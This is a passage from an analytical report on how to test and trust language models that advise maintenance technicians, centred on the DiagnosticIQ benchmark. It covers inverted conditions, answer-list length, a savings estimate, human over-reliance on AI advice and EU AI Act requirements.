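The new nouns in Bansal and colleagues' test didn't change the right answers, so the researchers didn't test inversion. A solver will follow a reversed comparison correctly if the model translates it correctly. But if the model writes "above" where the question has "below", the solver will draw a valid conclusion from the wrong premise.

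### Training on original and altered questions

Training on altered questions is a more direct remedy, but its value depends largely on whether the alterations change the answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on different wordings of factual questions. The trained model more often got every wording of a question right, and the improvement held across two question sets and different paraphrasing models. This training should help with rewording, but every wording of a question had the same answer. A model that learns only to ignore small changes might become more likely to keep its original answer when a condition is inverted.

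*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares training on 13 kinds of altered data, with changes to characters, words, sentences or a mixture of these. It doesn't test whether training on mixtures makes models more robust to each single kind of change, so it leaves partly open how far such training generalizes.

Older work on text classification trained models on edits that reverse the answer. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had people edit film reviews just enough to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Classifiers trained on the originals did badly on the edited reviews, while those trained on both did well on both. But in 2022, Nitish Joshi and He He found that this kind of training can keep a model from learning useful cues that the editors happened not to change. Training only on reversed comparisons might likewise do little to help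 a model with questions in which the duration or the running status changes.

Aarnes and Setty tried a version without training. They put false claims with altered numbers in the prompt, covering every kind of alteration in the test, and gave a sentence of evidence with each claim. The table shows how this affected the models' judgments of claims in which a percentage had been made negative, which they should reject, and of unaltered true claims, which they should accept.

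| Model | Negative claims rejected, no examples | Negative claims rejected, with examples | True claims accepted, no examples | True claims accepted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 59% | 88% | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 76% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 34% | 74% | 86% | 71% |

All four models rejected far more of the negative claims, but three of them also rejected noticeably more true claims. Part of their gain may therefore come from answering "false" more readily. Training on "None of the above" had a similar side effect in Llama 3 8B. Gemini without thinking lost only about a point on the true claims, so a general shift toward "false" can't explain most of its improvement. Since the prompt included an example of every alteration, the experiment doesn't measure how the models would handle a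 new one.

A training set for maintenance would need pairs of questions in which a reversed reading points to a different cause, and pairs in which the original cause still fits. Without the second kind, a model could score well by switching its answer whenever a question looked altered. Testing the model on kinds of change left out of training, such as a shorter duration or a different running status, would then show whether it had learned more than to spot a reversed comparison.

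## What can a robustness claim for a decision-support model rest on?

A model can withstand one kind of change and fail under another, so a robustness claim can be checked only if it specifies the change, the use and the measured result. For example, a vendor could claim that lengthening the list of possible causes from four to all 27 lowers the model's accuracy on a customer's chillers by at most five points.

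De Silva and colleagues state what they changed and what they found. The intended use is harder to determine, because they present DiagnosticIQ as a test of decision support for technicians, but its questions differ from the ones technicians face.

### What a technician needs to know

In the paper's opening example, a facility manager writes a rule and an operator receives the alarm. The rule doesn't determine what to inspect, so the operator has to decide whether to look for a blocked valve, a closed isolation valve, a slipping belt or vanes at the wrong angle.

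A high score on DiagnosticIQ doesn't show that a model can choose among a rule's own causes. The wrong options in a selection question come from other rules, so the model never has to choose between two causes from the same rule. If the rule is already in the system, ordinary software could answer almost every selection question by looking up which option is on the rule's list.

The test is closer to real use when no list of causes exists yet. De Silva and colleagues report that a new rule took about 30 minutes to code but much longer to test and document, work that included writing up causes and troubleshooting steps for technicians. A model could draft that list for an engineer to check. Their trial with 11 new rules is the closest to this use, but it is too small to show how accurate the drafts would be.

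A product may also contain more than a language model. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* describes Condition Insight Agent, a deployed system that combines work orders, sensor data and engineering knowledge about failures. Fixed procedures assemble the evidence, which limits what the model can conclude. Such a system could do better or worse than its model alone, so a buyer needs results for the whole product.

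### How long is the real list?

The rules in DiagnosticIQ refer to 193 distinct causes and actions. A product could offer all of them, or only those for the equipment in question. The second approach would leave 172 options for air handling units, 28 for computer-room air conditioners, 27 for chillers, 22 for pumps, 4 for meters and 1 for backup power supplies, which have only one rule. Ten options are therefore too few for some equipment and too many for other equipment.

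A model's score with ten options is a poor guide to its score with 193. Claude Opus 4.6 got 54.4% of selection questions right with ten options. If every added cause were as tempting as the existing distractors and all questions were equally hard, Luce's choice rule would predict about 5% with 193. But the hosted model that Rajput and colleagues tested lost only four points when they added off-topic categories to reach 255 options. A real menu would mix tempting and irrelevant causes, so the loss has to be measured directly.

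The same test should include lists that lack the right cause. Guo and colleagues found that, on difficult medical cases, each added distractor lowered GPT-5.2's rate of choosing "None of the above" three to four times as much as it lowered accuracy. A model might therefore stay fairly accurate as the list grows but become much worse at recognizing that nothing on it fits.

The scoring should also match what the product shows. If the product lists three possible causes, the score should measure how often the right one is among them. DiagnosticIQ gives such a list zero even when it includes the right cause, although a technician who can check three causes in ten minutes might find it useful. If each check means shutting down a machine, a single correct answer is much more useful than a list.

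### When would a reversed condition reach the model?

A working rule engine checks the conditions before it sends an alarm. If the chiller rule requires more than 5 kW, a chiller drawing 2 kW triggers no alarm, and the model never receives the question. In the system that De Silva and colleagues describe, technicians see only sets of conditions that have been met. A model that overlooks reversed comparisons would do no harm there as long as the rules are correct.

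Rules can be wrong, though. Suppose an engineer editing the chiller rule types "below 5 kW" instead of "above 5 kW". The engine now sends an alarm whenever a chiller has been off and drawn less than 5 kW for three hours, which is normal for a healthy idle chiller. If the model still suggests the oil heater, technicians will go and inspect heaters all over the site. A better answer would be that the readings look normal and someone should check the rule. Counting alarms would probably catch this mistake too, because the rule would suddenly fire for almost every idle chiller.

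DiagnosticIQ Aug resembles this case, but it doesn't cover changes to the thresholds. If the engineer raised the limit from 5 kW to 50 kW, the condition would still be "above", but an oil heater would no longer be a good explanation. A model could therefore pass an inversion test and still fail to account for a change in the threshold.

A model's ability to detect faulty sensors needs a different test. If a broken meter reports 6 kW for a chiller that is drawing no power, the engine treats the condition as met and the model receives the ordinary, uninverted question. The model can detect the fault only if another reading conflicts with the meter's. Some inverted questions happen to contain impossible readings, but a proper test would deliberately add one conflicting reading and check whether the model identifies the sensor as possibly faulty.

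Inversion matters most when people type their own questions, because no engine has checked the conditions. A technician might misremember a reading or ask what caused something that isn't a fault. Such questions usually come without answer options, so a buyer should also test free-text replies. A multiple-choice score can't show whether the model would say, without being prompted, that nothing is wrong.

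### What is the advice worth?

De Silva and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct recommendations are worth between $3.13 million and $4.82 million. The experts who wrote the rules gave each rule a range of savings, based on what happened when engineers took the right action. The estimate is the sum of these ranges for the model's correct answers.

The text describes the total as a sum over every correctly answered question, but the table caption refers to correctly answered rules. The text is more likely to be right, because a model usually gets some of a rule's questions right and others wrong, and the paper doesn't define when a whole rule counts as correct.

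If the published total is a sum over questions, it counts the same savings many times, because the questions were generated from only 118 rules. Gemini answered about 5,080 questions correctly, so each correct answer added about $620 to $950 on average. If those amounts are typical of the rules, counting each rule once would give only about $73,000 to $112,000. Generating more questions from the same rules would raise the published total without saving anyone more money.

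Real savings could still exceed either figure, because one rule can fire many times in many buildings. A forecast would need the number of alarms per year, which the estimate doesn't include. It would also have to subtract the savings from faults that technicians would find without the model.

The estimate values wrong advice at zero. That is too high when the advice costs money, for example when a technician replaces a working part while the real fault continues. De Silva and colleagues call the zero value conservative because a wrong action may still save some energy.

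Gemini ranked first on savings although Opus answered more questions correctly, which supports the narrower point that accuracy alone doesn't determine a model's value. Gemini's lead in savings was only about 3% at the low end of the range and 2% at the high end, and De Silva and colleagues give no margin of error.

The cost of errors can change the choice of model much more. Suppose two models each receive 100 alarms. Model A gives advice on all of them, while Model B leaves 22 difficult ones to engineers, who handle them as they do now. Each correct piece of advice saves $600.

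| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 78 | 70 |
| Wrong advice | 22 | 8 |
| No advice | 0 | 22 |
| Net value if wrong advice costs nothing | $46,800 | $42,000 |
| Net value if each wrong answer costs $500 | $35,800 | $38,000 |

Model A gets more of the 100 alarms right, but Model B is worth more once a wrong answer costs over about $343, because A's 14 extra wrong answers then cost more than its eight extra right answers save.

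A model like B may be hard to find. When the only choices in the medical tests by Guo and colleagues were one wrong answer and "I need assistance", the 17 models chose assistance 36% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. DiagnosticIQ's basic version doesn't offer that option, so its scores can't show whether a model would leave an alarm to an engineer when it should.

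### Do people catch wrong advice?

The example assumes that technicians follow all the advice they receive. If they rejected half of the wrong advice at no cost and followed all the right advice, Model A would be worth $41,300 and Model B $40,000. Model B is the better choice only if technicians follow more than about 69% of the wrong advice, so a buyer needs to know how much of it they follow.

The most relevant experiments come from medicine. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations.

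An earlier experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations reduce the harm from biased AI advice. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased model. The biased advice lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points below the baseline.

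*AI Consilium (2026)*, a benchmark of second opinions for medical teams, reviews this experiment alongside two newer trials. In a 2025 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient care than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI opinions improved diagnosis whether doctors saw them before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI again had no clear advantage over the AI alone. If doctors had reliably caught the model's mistakes and kept its right answers, they should have scored higher than the model did alone.

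None of these trials involved maintenance, and a drop in accuracy doesn't measure the share of wrong advice that people accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* notes that over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The 69% threshold therefore has to be compared with measurements from the workplace.

Trust in a model doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. This is only mildly reassuring for maintenance. People can decide how much to give based on their own values, but a technician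 may ask for advice because they don't know the answer.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution (2026)* argues that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool (2026)*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A technician might confirm in a few minutes that an oil heater is drawing power, but ruling out a badly calibrated pressure sensor could take much longer.

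The expert who rejected Mistral Large's fluent but wrong explanation of the pump question knew what the rule was meant to detect, but many technicians wouldn't have. De Silva and colleagues gave 40 questions to nine practitioners, and seven of the 29 models outscored the best practitioner on them. Someone who follows a model more accurate than they are will usually benefit, but may have little basis for recognizing its mistakes.

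AI advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. Since models often pick a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", a technician could still confidently make a repair in response to an alarm that neither they nor the model understands.

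One remedy that *Trusting the Tool* describes is to have people decide before they see the advice. A maintenance product could ask for the technician's first guess and then show its recommendation. To test this, the buyer could include some recommendations known to be wrong in a supervised trial and count how many the technicians accept.

### What do regulators require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their lifetime, but it sets no minimum score. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people.

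These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

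Many maintenance advisers will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended definition of a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the amending law, a system meant solely to assist users, optimize performance or make a service more efficient doesn't have a safety function. A tool that explains why an office chiller wastes electricity seems to fit that description, but one that helps operators respond to dangerous pressure in a gas network might not, because its failure could endanger people.

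The European Parliament and Council moved AI in machinery out of the direct scope of Article 15 and told the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Medical devices remain directly covered, but the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate protections in medical-device law.

Official standards could eventually specify how to test robustness. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, after missing two deadlines. The rest were still in development.

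In 2021, the United States Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend testing under clinically relevant conditions and considering the performance of the person and the AI together. They don't create legal obligations by themselves.

Article 15 and these principles both give reasons to test models with longer answer lists or inverted conditions where such tests match the use, though neither specifically calls for them. A provider can hardly show that a system is resilient to inconsistent inputs without testing it on some, and a four-option exam is weak evidence about a device that has to choose from an open-ended set of diagnoses. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely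 on them. A trial with planted errors would help measure that tendency.

### What should a buyer ask for?

The most useful evidence would come from a trial on the buyer's own equipment. The program behind the DiagnosticIQ rules monitored savings for six months after engineers acted on alarms, and a vendor could do the same after engineers act on a model's advice. Before such a trial, a buyer can ask for the following.

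| Evidence | Finding behind the request |
|---|---|
| Results for the exact version and the complete product, repeated after every update | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost six points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on DiagnosticIQ |
| Accuracy at the list length in use, with plausible causes for the same equipment | Opus 4.6 lost 23 points on selection questions when the list grew to ten options and the added distractors were harder |
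| Accuracy in choosing among the causes listed for one rule | DiagnosticIQ takes the wrong options in its selection questions from other rules |
| Scores under instructions that state how many answers to give | o1 listed 2.6 options on average with ten available, although only one was right |
| Answers before and after changes to directions, thresholds and sensor readings, with the two-by-two control for "None of the above" | Opus kept the original answer on 63% of inverted questions, but without that control the cause is unclear |
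| Answers to the test questions from certified engineers who haven't seen the key | None of the nine practitioners chose the keyed answer on 12 of 40 questions |
| The number of separate rules tested, with margins of error that account for related questions | The leading models' scores don't differ significantly when each rule counts as one observation |
| The rate at which the product declines to answer when no listed cause fits | When the right answer was missing from difficult medical cases, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time |
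| Net savings per actual fault, including the cost of wrong advice | The published savings estimate treats wrong advice as worth zero and probably counts each rule many times |
| The share of planted wrong advice that technicians act on | Deliberately wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy even after training in AI |
| Tests of any remedy on both changed and unchanged cases | Examples of false claims helped models reject them but also made some models reject true ones |

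Which tests matter most depends on the product's input. If the product only receives alarms from a well-tested rule engine, testing inverted conditions matters less than testing how well the model chooses among the causes associated with each rule. If technicians can type any question, tests with reversed readings and healthy machines should come first.
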